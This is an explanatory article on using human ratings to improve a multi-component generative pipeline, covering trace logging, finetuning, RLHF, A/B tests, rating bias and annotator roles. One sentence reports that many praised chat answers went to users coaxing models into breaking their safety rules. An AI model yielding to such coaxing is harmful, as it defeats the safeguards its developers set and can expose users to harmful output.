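# Improving a generative pipeline from human ratings: finetuning, reinforcement learning and A/B tests of its components

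## What a rated pipeline is and what can be changed in it

A generative pipeline is a chain of model calls and tools that turns an input, such as a question, into a text, an image or an action. Each step is a component, such as a language model working under a particular prompt (the written instructions it receives with every request), a search engine or a filter. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods for improving such chains, calls them "compound AI systems" and notes that other researchers write of multi-agent systems or language model programs.

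A rating is a person's judgement of a pipeline's output, given as a thumb up or down, a score, a choice between two outputs or a correction. The team that runs the pipeline can use ratings to train its models, by supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning, or to compare two versions of the pipeline in an A/B test.

### One request through an example pipeline

One example of a rated pipeline is a question-answering service with four components. The query writer, a language model, turns the user's question into search terms. The search engine returns passages and is frozen, meaning nobody trains it. The drafter, a second model call, writes an answer from the passages, and the editor, a third, tightens the draft. The user sees the edited answer with a thumb up and a thumb down beneath it. The service handles 10,000 runs a day. Users rate 2% of them, or 200, and leave the other 9,800 unrated.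 Of the ratings, 70% are positive, which makes 140 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down.

The service and its figures are invented, but the design is close to that of a published experiment. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a pipeline with a query generator, a frozen search engine over Wikipedia and a reader that answers yes or no from the passage it receives. They used an automatic check of the final answer in place of a user's rating.

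Suppose a user asks whether a cat is allowed on a certain night train. The query writer produces "night train pets cat carrier rules". The search engine returns five passages, including the railway's pet policy. The drafter writes that cats travel free in a carrier and adds the carrier's maximum size. The editor, whose prompt asks for brevity, cuts the sentence about size. The user gives the answer a thumbs down.

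That thumb is a final score, one number for the whole run, and it does not show which component was at fault. The editor's cut is an obvious possible cause, but the policy page may have been out of date, or the user may have hoped for a different rule. Working out how much each component contributed to a final score is called credit assignment, and it requires a record of the intermediate steps.

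### What the trace must hold

The trace records every component's input, output and version for one run. For the cat question, it should hold the user's words, the search terms, the passages with their identifiers and ranking scores, the draft and the edited answer. It should also hold the version of each prompt, each model and the search index, because a thumbs-down for last month's editor is weak evidence about this month's editor. A rating arrives after the run has finished, if it arrives at all, so each run needs an identifier that lets the service attach the rating later.

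The trace must also record the experimental arm, which is the pipeline version randomly assigned to the user. Without it, no later analysis can separate the ratings of different versions.

*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024), which describes work on an assistant for estate agents, treats logged traces as a precondition for human review. Husain's team built its own trace viewer because reviewers otherwise had to consult the trace log and the customer database side by side to understand what the assistant had done. The viewer also showed whether a run came from a real user or a synthetic test question.

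Standard logging software covers much of the list. OpenTelemetry, an open logging project, has a catalogue of field names called *Gen AI* (now in a separate repository). It includes fields for input and output messages, instructions, sampling settings, search queries, retrieved documents, the prompt's name and an evaluation score. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which can differ when a general name such as "gpt-4" points to a dated version. It has no field for the experimental arm or for token probabilities, so a team must add those itself.

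OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the text of messages opt-in and warns that the text probably contains personal data. A team that keeps the defaults may discover months later that it has stored model names and token counts but no answers it could train on.

### Output probabilities, and why to store them

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns an output probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one token using these probabilities. After "Cats travel", for example, the drafter might give "free" a probability of 0.6 and "only" 0.2. The output probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Further training changes the weights, making some outputs more likely and others less likely.

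Reinforcement learning uses a model's sampled outputs to estimate how that model should change. If the outputs came from a slightly different model, the estimate is biased. The usual remedy is to weight each output by how likely the current model is to produce it, relative to the model that sampled it, so an output that is now twice as likely counts double. *Importance Sampling*, from the documentation of Thinking Machines, a company that hosts model training, describes this correction, which relies on probabilities recorded during sampling.

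The two models can assign different probabilities to the same output even when their weights are identical. One program usually generates the outputs and another does the training, and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in numerical precision and in the order of arithmetic operations. Storing the probabilities during generation is therefore more accurate than recomputing them afterwards, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction requires the generating program to return the values it used.

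Old model versions are worth keeping for the same reason. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies training systems in which generation and learning run at the same time. By the time an output reaches the learner, the system may have discarded the model version that wrote it. Without that version, the system can't separate numerical mismatch from real changes in the model. The paper describes three exact ways to avoid this problem: keeping snapshots of old weights, running a separate model to compute the old probabilities, or interrupting generation before each update. A team that replaces its drafter every month has an easier job, but it should also archive the weights it retires.

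Many commercial models return no probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's compatibility layer ignores requests for them. Microsoft has listed them as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message to the same effect. A pipeline built on rented models will often have to leave this field empty, but supervised finetuning and A/B tests do not need it.

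### What can be changed

Lee and colleagues divide the settings of a component into textual ones, chiefly the prompt, and numerical ones, such as the model's weights and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. They also distinguish methods that keep the pipeline's structure fixed from those that may change it, and their survey includes 13 of each. Only ten of the 26 methods require finetuning a model, so most can improve a pipeline without changing the weights.

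The prompt is the easiest part to change. In the example, someone could add "keep every condition and limit" to the editor's instructions, and the next request would use the new wording. A language model can also propose the wording. *TextResNet* (2026) gives a model one component's role, its current prompt and a batch of failures from several traces, and asks for a better prompt. It tells the model not to mention specific entities from the failures, so that the new prompt doesn't fit only those cases, and to ignore feedback that belongs to other components. Teams increasingly have to track prompt versions themselves. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the prompts it stored for developers and told them to move the text into their own code.

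Each component can also run on a different model. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared pipelines that used one model everywhere with pipelines that matched models to components, and found that matching raised accuracy by 5% to 70%. In one test, the first component had to find a given entry in a table of 200, and the second had to solve the small sum in it, which depended on whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right entry but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro could do the sum but picked the wrong entry. With Claude as the first component and Gemini as the second, the pipeline answered every question correctly. The models date from 2024 and the scoring was automatic, so the range is a poor guide to what a team would gain today as judged by its users. The size of the search will remain a problem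 with newer models. Ten candidate models give 1,000 combinations for the three model calls in the example, so Chen and colleagues' procedure changes one component at a time.

Changing the weights requires access to them, which now depends heavily on the supplier. OpenAI's finetuning service has offered supervised, preference-based and reinforcement training. OpenAI closed self-serve finetuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027. Models already finetuned will work until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027.

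Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are the main alternative. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a hosted service that trains such models, from one billion to more than a trillion parameters, and lets customers download the result. It offers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines says LoRA lowers the cost by letting several training runs share the same pool of machines. The company's first model, Inkling, could be finetuned on Tinker at its release in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

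The team can also change the tools and the order of steps. It cannot train the frozen search engine, but it can replace it. It can add a component that checks the edited answer against the passages, let the drafter trigger a second search, or skip the editor when the draft is already short. Any change early in the chain alters what the later components receive. With a new query writer, the drafter receives different passages, so ratings collected with the old query writer reflect the drafter's performance on a somewhat different task.

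### Three ways to use the ratings

Supervised finetuning is further training of a model to reproduce chosen example outputs. The team collects runs that users approved, or answers that a reviewer has corrected, and adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely given the same input. For the drafter, one training example consists of the question and passages as input and the stored draft as output. The user gave the thumb up to the edited answer, so treating it as approval of the draft is an assumption. SiriuS, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues review, relies on this assumption for every model component. It gathers runs with high final scores and finetunes each component on its own inputs and outputs. Husain's team made the assistant's final output editable so that reviewers could fix small mistakes and keep the corrected text for training. An answer with a thumb down and no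 correction can't be used for supervised finetuning because it provides no good output to imitate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on its own new outputs, each given a reward, a number for how good it is. People cannot rate every output, so the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes one step of reinforcement learning. A sampler generates outputs and records their probabilities. The learner recomputes those probabilities with its own program and may compare them with those of a reference model, a frozen copy from the start of training. This comparison allows a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The learner then updates the weights and sends them back to the sampler. Outputs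 from the version now being trained are on-policy data. The example's logged answers stop being on-policy once the drafter's weights change, so RLHF keeps needing new outputs. The 200 daily ratings can still train the reward model that scores those new outputs.

An A/B test randomly assigns users or requests to two or more versions and compares the results. Half the traffic might get the current editor and half an editor with the new prompt, while everything else stays the same. Each version receives about 100 ratings a day. If the share of thumbs up is 70% for one version and 73.5% for the other, the lift, or relative change, is 5%. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the editor, but small differences take many ratings to establish. Husain ranks A/B testing as the most expensive form of evaluation and would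 reserve it for fairly mature products.

An A/B test only chooses between existing versions. If both editors delete the carrier size, the test may find the one that annoys users less, but the cat's owner still doesn't get the answer. Supervised finetuning and RLHF create new versions, but training doesn't show whether users prefer them. A team can therefore train a new drafter with either technique and A/B test it against the old one.

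| Requirement | Supervised finetuning | RLHF | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Yes, directly or through a hosted service | Yes, directly or through a hosted service | No |
| Ratings | Approved or corrected outputs; at most 140 thumbs up a day in the example | Ratings of good and bad outputs, as thumbs, scores or choices, enough to train a reward model; 200 a day in the example | The same form of rating in every arm; about 100 per arm a day in the example |
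| Fresh outputs | No, stored traces are enough | Yes, throughout training | Yes, from ordinary service |
| Live traffic | Only to collect user ratings | Only to collect user ratings | Yes, split at random |
| Compute | Moderate: training on a fixed set of examples | Highest: repeated generation, scoring and training | Little beyond running both versions |

The experiment by Cao and colleagues indicates how much work the method in the RLHF column involves, although they used an automatic reward. They first finetuned their question-answering pipeline for three passes through the data, then trained it with reinforcement learning for another ten, sampling outputs in groups of eight.

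### Annotators and users

Ratings come from two kinds of people, and the trace should record which. A user asks their own question, sees only the final answer, and may or may not rate it. A paid annotator judges outputs that the team selects, usually under written guidelines, and can do work that few users would do unpaid, such as comparing two answers or rewriting a bad one. On one project, Husain sent a colleague a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 outputs every few days, and the colleague marked each output good or bad, critiqued it, and wrote the response the model should have given. Such a batch is smaller than one day's thumbs in the example, but it gives a team far more material to train on.

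Annotators rate answers to other people's questions, so they have to guess what the person who asked would have found useful. They can also judge the components separately, for instance by rating the query writer's search terms, which users never see.

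## What human ratings record and leave out

Users can respond to an answer in several ways, which take different amounts of effort and give the team different information. Instead of collecting a thumbs down on the cat answer, the team could have asked the user to rate it from one to five stars or to choose the better of two answers. The user could also have written "you left out the carrier size", edited the answer to add the size, asked the question again, or left.

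| Form of rating | Cost | How often it arrives | What the team learns about the cat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | One click | Rarely | This user disliked it, for an unknown reason |
| Stars | One click and a judgement of degree | Rarely | How much the user disliked it, on that user's own scale |
| Choice between two answers | A second generated answer and the time to read both | As often as the team asks or pays for it | Which answer is better, though both may be wrong |
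| Written comment | Some typing | Rarely | Often the fault itself |
| Edit | The most work, and some knowledge of the subject | Rarely, unless editing is part of the user's job | A corrected answer, ready for supervised finetuning |
| Behaviour, such as asking again or leaving | Nothing beyond ordinary use | Often | Something may have gone wrong |

### How sparse the ratings are

For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button, about one for every 600 sessions. The same sessions contained 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased questions and 10,337 repeated ones.

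Data on user behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. Some people repeat a request for a poem because they want another one, not because the first was bad. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because they are satisfied with it or to complain about it.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret follow-up questions. Suppose the cat's owner asks how big the carrier may be. *WildReward* (2026), which draws about 186,000 graded answers from chat logs, treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of involvement and therefore of approval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for missing information as negative feedback. The negative label is correct for the cat answer, since the editor had deleted the size, but a rule based only on the follow-up can't detect that deletion.

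The tone of the user's next message is another source of feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns. A language model classified about 8% of their messages as showing approval or annoyance, and annoyance was seven times as common as approval. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs in 75% of cases.

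*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze to predict which answers people prefer, and finds the mouse data more useful. Part of the effect comes from scrolling, which only long answers require, so the signal is partly a measure of length.

One person's four stars may be another's three, and asking people to choose the better of two answers avoids this problem. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually train on these choices and keep scores as supplementary information. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be bad, since one answer wins even when both make the same mistake.

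Human choices are also expensive to collect. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small, and expects teams to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Paying for choices doesn't remove annotators' habits. Lambert warns that people tend to favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and appealing openings.

### Who gives a rating

The example service received 140 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, so 70% of its ratings are positive. This equals the share of satisfied users only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

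Suppose that 8,750 of the day's 10,000 runs satisfied the user and 1,250 did not. If 1.6% of the satisfied users and 4.8% of the dissatisfied ones click, the service receives 140 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. The ratings are then 70% positive, which is 17.5 percentage points below the true satisfaction rate of 87.5%.

In general, let q be the true share of satisfied users, and let k be the dissatisfied users' rating rate divided by the satisfied users' rate. The observed share of thumbs up is then

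p = q / (q + k(1 − q)),

which rearranges to q = kp / (1 − p + kp). The team can see p but not k, and the same 200 thumbs are consistent with very different values of q:

| k | Satisfied runs and their rating rate | Dissatisfied runs and their rating rate | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,750 at 1.6% | 1,250 at 4.8% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 7,000 at 2% | 3,000 at 2% | 70% |
| 1/3 | 4,375 at 3.2% | 5,625 at 1.07% | 44% |

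With 200 ratings, chance produces an error of about six points either way. More ratings would shrink that error but not the 44-point range in the table, which comes from not knowing k.

Comparisons between two versions of a pipeline are safer, provided k, the ratio of dissatisfied users' rating rate to satisfied users' rating rate, stays the same. With k at 3, a rise in true satisfaction from 87.5% to 90% lifts the observed share of thumbs up from 70% to 75%, which is the right direction but twice the true gain. But suppose a new editor raises the share of satisfied users who rate from 1.6% to 2% without satisfying anyone new. From 10,000 users, the service then collects 175 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, so the observed share rises from 70% to 74.5% while true satisfaction stays at 87.5%.

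Whether users rate an output also depends on its type. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chat models in a deployed product, finds that users often give no thumbs-up or thumbs-down to an early clarifying question and react instead to the concrete answer that follows. A pipeline trained on these ratings may therefore undervalue a component that asks good questions.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested whether statistics could recover true satisfaction. They used a public collection of model answers that GPT-4 had already scored, and counted a score of seven or more out of ten as satisfactory, which gave a true rate of 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who differed in how often they left ratings. When dissatisfied users in some topics were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw share of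 positive ratings was 26%, an error of 36 points. The error was 18 points when dissatisfied users were at most three times as likely to respond, and 43 points when they were up to 30 times as likely.

Weighting the topics by their share of all traffic helped only a little, because the bias was also present within each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan explain that the ratings alone cannot determine quality. Each topic supplies two figures, the number of ratings and the number of positive ones, but has three unknowns: quality, the satisfied users' rating rate and the dissatisfied users' rating rate. When they added rough assumptions about the two rates, the estimate improved to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it is too wide to guide most product decisions.

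They also maintain that any operator can determine those assumptions from the feedback channel. The table above casts doubt on this. A channel shows the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, which is a different quantity from k. Their report of a real deployment, in which 34% of feedback was positive but true quality was 83%, should be treated with similar caution, because the 83% is their company's own estimate. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to rate as satisfied users.

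Economists have studied the same problem in online markets, where some buyers leave no feedback. Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, proposed a correction for markets where buyer and seller can each report on the other, but in a question-answering service only one side gives feedback. Another approach divides the number of positive comments by all sales, including those that received no comment. Chicago Booth illustrates it with two eBay sellers who have identical published scores, each based on 99 positive comments and one negative. The seller with 120 sales gets 82.5% by this measure, and the seller with 150 gets 66%.

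Biased ratings can still be informative to someone who understands the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimated that buyers could identify an eBay seller's type with more than 95% accuracy after 25 transactions. But they needed a survey and eBay's internal records to calibrate their model. A pipeline team can get information beyond its user ratings by paying annotators to judge a random sample of runs, most of which no user will have rated.

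### Stars and search clicks at eBay

Studies that count and correlate ratings cannot show whether training on them would help. Nam and colleagues, for instance, found that developers who wrote more positive messages were slightly more likely to use the assistant again in the next four weeks, with a correlation of 0.15. This may be because patient people both write politely and stick with their tools. Testing whether ratings help requires comparing a model trained with them to one trained on the same outputs without them.

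In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues examined eBay shoppers' ratings of machine translations and trained on them. eBay machine-translated product titles from English into Spanish, and shoppers rated the translations from one to five stars. The team had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The experts also agreed little with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Three other annotators, who only had to accept or reject the shoppers' ratings, accepted 42%. The shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or the purchase instead of the translation.

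The training results support this. The original model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Training directly on the stars gave 28.2, and so did training on randomised stars. Finetuning on five-star translations alone raised the score to 34.4, but finetuning on a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, and finetuning on the full set raised it to 34.5. The improvement came from training on product titles, which the model had never seen before, rather than from the stars.

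Search clicks worked better. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team stored the query with the title. It then rewarded the model for using the shopper's words, so that someone who searched for *candado* (padlock) would see that word and not *cerradura*. The measured match between titles and queries was 68%, compared with 46% for the original model and 63% for a model trained on the same titles without this reward. BLEU barely changed, from 34.4 to 34.5.

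Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that implicit feedback improved their translation model and explicit ratings did not. However, the improvement was mostly in the outcome that the reward measured, and the useful information was in the query as much as in the click. The model is long obsolete, but comparing real ratings with randomised ones is still a good test for any team that believes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are improving its drafter.

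### Feedback in chat logs

Liu and colleagues looked for feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat holds logs from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS holds logs from a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback was common and mostly negative. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. For larger samples, they used GPT-4o-mini, which had found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, so the patterns in those samples are approximate.

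In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS went to users who were coaxing a model into breaking its safety rules. A team that trained on every answer its users praised would train partly on answers like these.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, once from the original question alone and once with the complaint as well. The researchers finetuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each kind of rewrite and had GPT-4 grade the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short exchanges, the complaints helped in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, they lowered the score in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. Models trained on rewrites of randomly chosen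 answers scored highest on WildBench, so the complaints did not help to pick out useful examples either.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback brings improvements that model judges fail to detect. They dispute the idea that this feedback is too noisy to use.

The main experiment started from good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics. A model planted four kinds of error in these, producing 2,000 damaged answers. One example drops the condition from a database command, so the command deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair each answer, with and without a comment explaining the fix. They also tried to repair 1,000 answers from real chats, using what the users had written.

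| Repairing model | Planted errors: without feedback | Planted errors: with feedback | Real chats: without feedback | Real chats: with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two repairs of each answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues focused on cases where only the repair with feedback had worked, so the right choice was clear. For Gemini 3 Flash's repairs, the judge chose correctly in 55% of these cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real chats. It did better with Qwen3-8B's repairs, at 81% and 54%. The researchers suggest that a judge tends to miss the same faults that a model of similar ability fails to find on its own, and that changes in style sway it.

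Hong and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked an answer. All 26 predicted approval too often. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, recognised 62% of the answers users had disliked, and DeepSeek V3 recognised 12%. A judge that Hong and colleagues trained on user feedback recognised 72%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much a comment adds to a thumbs down. In a smaller trial, Qwen3-8B repaired 49% of planted errors with no feedback and 60% when the feedback stated only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs down can convey. It repaired 66% when the feedback described the fault and 81% when the feedback explained the fix.

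Their case is weaker for real chats than for planted errors. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each repair had worked, and its judgments agreed well with human ones for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real chats (0.24). They also set aside about half of the real feedback because it expressed a personal wish, such as a user's later remark that a pasta recipe should be vegan. A team working with raw logs would have to do the same filtering.

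More importantly, they trained nothing. They gave the model the comment and had it repair that one answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such comments teaches a model to answer other people better, and got mixed results. Their GPT-4 grader may have missed some improvements, but that does not easily explain a fall of 20 points. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench's questions state clearly what the user wants. For now, the evidence supports using a complaint to fix the answer it refers to, but the benefit of training on complaints is still unproven.

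### Whose ratings should count

eBay's experts disagreed with one another about the same titles, and a team in that position has to decide whether the disagreement is error or a legitimate difference of opinion. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely make explicit.

Designers may use annotators to apply the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to review themselves. If the designers of the example service want short answers, the annotators should prefer short answers, whatever their own taste. The designers can select annotators who agree with them, test them against the designers' own labels and overrule them freely. Disagreement is then noise, and a majority vote is usually enough. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model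 to their own preferences. They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

In other projects, annotators provide evidence about something the designers don't know. For factual questions, such as the railway's pet policy, expertise should decide whose ratings count, and agreement among experts is a good sign. For questions about what a community finds offensive, the team needs a representative sample or people who know the community well. Disagreement is then part of the answer, so the team should give the reward model a 60–40 split as 60–40 instead of keeping only the majority's rating.

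In Coyne's remaining role, annotators represent the public and have the authority to decide what the system should do, and the designers accept the result even when they disagree. Coyne recommends this for political controversies, where reasonable people differ and the public has a claim to be heard. No single annotator has this authority, the group must be random or representative, and the developer must agree to be bound by its decision. Removing dissenters would defeat the purpose, and how to combine votes becomes a question of fairness, including whether minorities should get extra weight.

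These roles conflict when a team mixes them carelessly. For example, a company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its staff cannot present the remaining ratings as the public's view. Given a vague instruction to judge whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", an annotator may apply company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree, and proposes collecting ratings of style, accuracy and offensiveness separately, with different people and different rules for each. That would cost more, and the argument is philosophical. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change annotators' judgements but does not run any.

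Users who click thumbs fit these roles badly. They don't know what the designers want, and they aren't a representative group because they choose whether to rate. The cat's owner, for example, asked about the railway's rules because they didn't know them. A thumb is direct evidence only of whether one user was pleased, so the service should ask annotators with access to the pet policy whether the answer was correct.

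## Supervised finetuning on approved and corrected outputs

Supervised finetuning uses approved and corrected outputs as targets for a component to reproduce.

### The loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model reproduces the chosen outputs. Let x be an input, y\* the chosen output, and π(y\* | x) the probability that the model assigns to y\* given x. The loss, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines it, is the average negative log-probability of the chosen outputs:

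L = −average of log π(y\* | x) over all examples.

The probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In the earlier example, the drafter gave "free" a probability of 0.6 after "Cats travel". If the approved draft has "free" next, the token adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. If it has "only", with a probability of 0.2, the token adds 1.61. Training changes the weights to reduce the total loss, so tokens to which the model gave a low probability tend to affect the weights most.

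Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that trainers usually compute the loss only on the output tokens. The drafter therefore learns to write drafts, not the question or the passages. The loss treats every token of the chosen output as correct, so if an approved draft has five true sentences and one false one, the drafter learns the false sentence along with the true ones.

### From approved runs to training examples

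*DSPy* (2023), which introduced a framework for building pipelines of model calls, runs a pipeline on training inputs and stores every component's input and output whenever the final answer passes a check. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, finetuned models on such records. For the example service, the procedure would be:

1. Run the pipeline and store the traces.
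2. Keep the runs whose final answer a person approved.
3. Split each of these runs into one training example per component, which pairs that component's input with its output. The editor's example, for instance, pairs the draft with the edited answer.
4. Finetune a separate model for each component, or one model on all the examples together, as Soylu and colleagues did.
5. Run the whole new pipeline on held-out requests, which supplied no training examples, and compare it with the old one.
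6. Collect traces from the new pipeline and repeat.

The service's 140 daily thumbs up would yield 420 training examples. The check in step 5 has to cover the whole pipeline because a retrained query writer changes what the drafter reads. Step 6 matters because old traces become less useful. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a result by Qin and Springenberg that finetuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward directly. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that produced the data.

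Soylu and colleagues tested the method on questions that require two Wikipedia searches. Their pipeline had two query writers, a frozen search engine and an answer writer. They used 1,000 training questions with known answers. They also tried placing a few successful runs in each component's prompt as examples, which leaves the weights unchanged.

| Correct answers to two-search questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
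|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 17.2% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finetuned on successful runs | 22.9% | 12.2% | 34.8% |
| Successful runs placed in the prompts | 33.8% | 33.3% | 46.9% |
| Prompts, then finetuning, then prompts again | 37.6% | 34.8% | 46.7% |

The experiments used the same three models on school mathematics and flower classification. In all eight cases where both methods could be tried, putting examples in the prompt worked better than finetuning alone. The models are old and small, and an automatic check replaced the human rating, but the prompt method is so much cheaper that a team should try it first.

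Repeating the finetuning could also lower scores. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3 scored 75.1% after one round and 44.1% after two. For the flowers, Llama 2 produced too few correct answers to finetune on.

### How reliable approval is for each component

To estimate how often a thumbs up means that every component did acceptable work, suppose that the query writer, the drafter and the editor each do so 80% of the time, independently, and that the answer is good only if all three do. Suppose also that the rater misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

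In 1,000 runs, 512 answers (0.8³ × 1,000) are good and 488 are bad. The rater approves 461 of the good ones and 49 of the bad ones, 510 in total. The drafter fails in 200 runs, all of which end in a bad answer, and the rater approves 20 of these by mistake.

| | Drafter's work acceptable | Drafter's work faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 490 | 20 | 510 |
| Rater rejects | 310 | 180 | 490 |

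The drafter's output was faulty in 20 of the 510 approved runs (about 4%) and acceptable in 310 of the 490 rejected runs (about 63%). The same figures hold for the query writer and the editor. Approval is therefore a usable label for every component, since it raises the share of acceptable outputs from 80% to 96%. A team that treated every component's output in a rejected run as bad would be wrong most of the time, so it needs other methods to find which components were at fault.

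The 4% depends on how often the rater approves bad answers and how often the pipeline produces good ones. If the rater approved half of the bad answers instead of a tenth, the drafter would be faulty in 14% of approved runs. If only 10% of answers were good and the rater still misjudged a tenth of both the good and the bad answers, half of all approved answers would be bad.

Components can also correct one another's mistakes. If the editor removes a false sentence from a draft and the user approves the edited answer, the drafter then trains on the original draft, which still contains the false sentence.

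### Rejection sampling

A user normally sees one answer per request, so approved traces contain only the pipeline's first attempt. Rejection sampling draws several outputs for the same input, scores them, keeps the best and finetunes on those. Lambert says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used it to train language models, and suggests drawing 10 to 30 or more outputs per input at a temperature high enough to make them differ. For the cat question, the drafter could write ten drafts. No user will read all ten, so a reward model or an annotator has to score them.

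Keeping the best output for each input retains every input, even those with only poor outputs. Keeping the highest-scoring outputs overall avoids poor outputs but favours easy inputs. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias in systems that draw an equal number of outputs for every input and keep all the correct ones.

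Suppose the drafter is right 90% of the time about timetables and 5% of the time about pet policies. Ten drafts per question will yield an average of nine usable examples for each timetable question and 0.5 for each pet question, and about 60% of pet questions will yield none. Most of the training examples then come from questions the drafter could already answer. Drawing more drafts for hard questions helps but takes more work.

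Researchers disagree about how much worse rejection sampling performs than reinforcement learning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple version of rejection sampling was competitive on reasoning tasks with GRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods. It attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts for which every answer was wrong.

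*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports a larger gap. On a synthetic counting task, GRPO beat rejection sampling by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points with the same prompts and automatic checker. Three rounds of rejection sampling recovered only 3.2 of the 10.9 points, and no change to the training data recovered most of the gap. The researchers committed to their predictions before training, which makes the result more credible, but they tested only one small model on one kind of task. Neither paper used human ratings.

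### Corrections as targets

A correction provides a training target even when the pipeline has failed. Suppose the draft included the carrier's maximum size, the editor removed it, and the cat's owner added it back. The draft paired with the corrected answer is a good training example for the editor, which should have kept the size. The correction isn't useful for training the drafter, because the draft already included the size.

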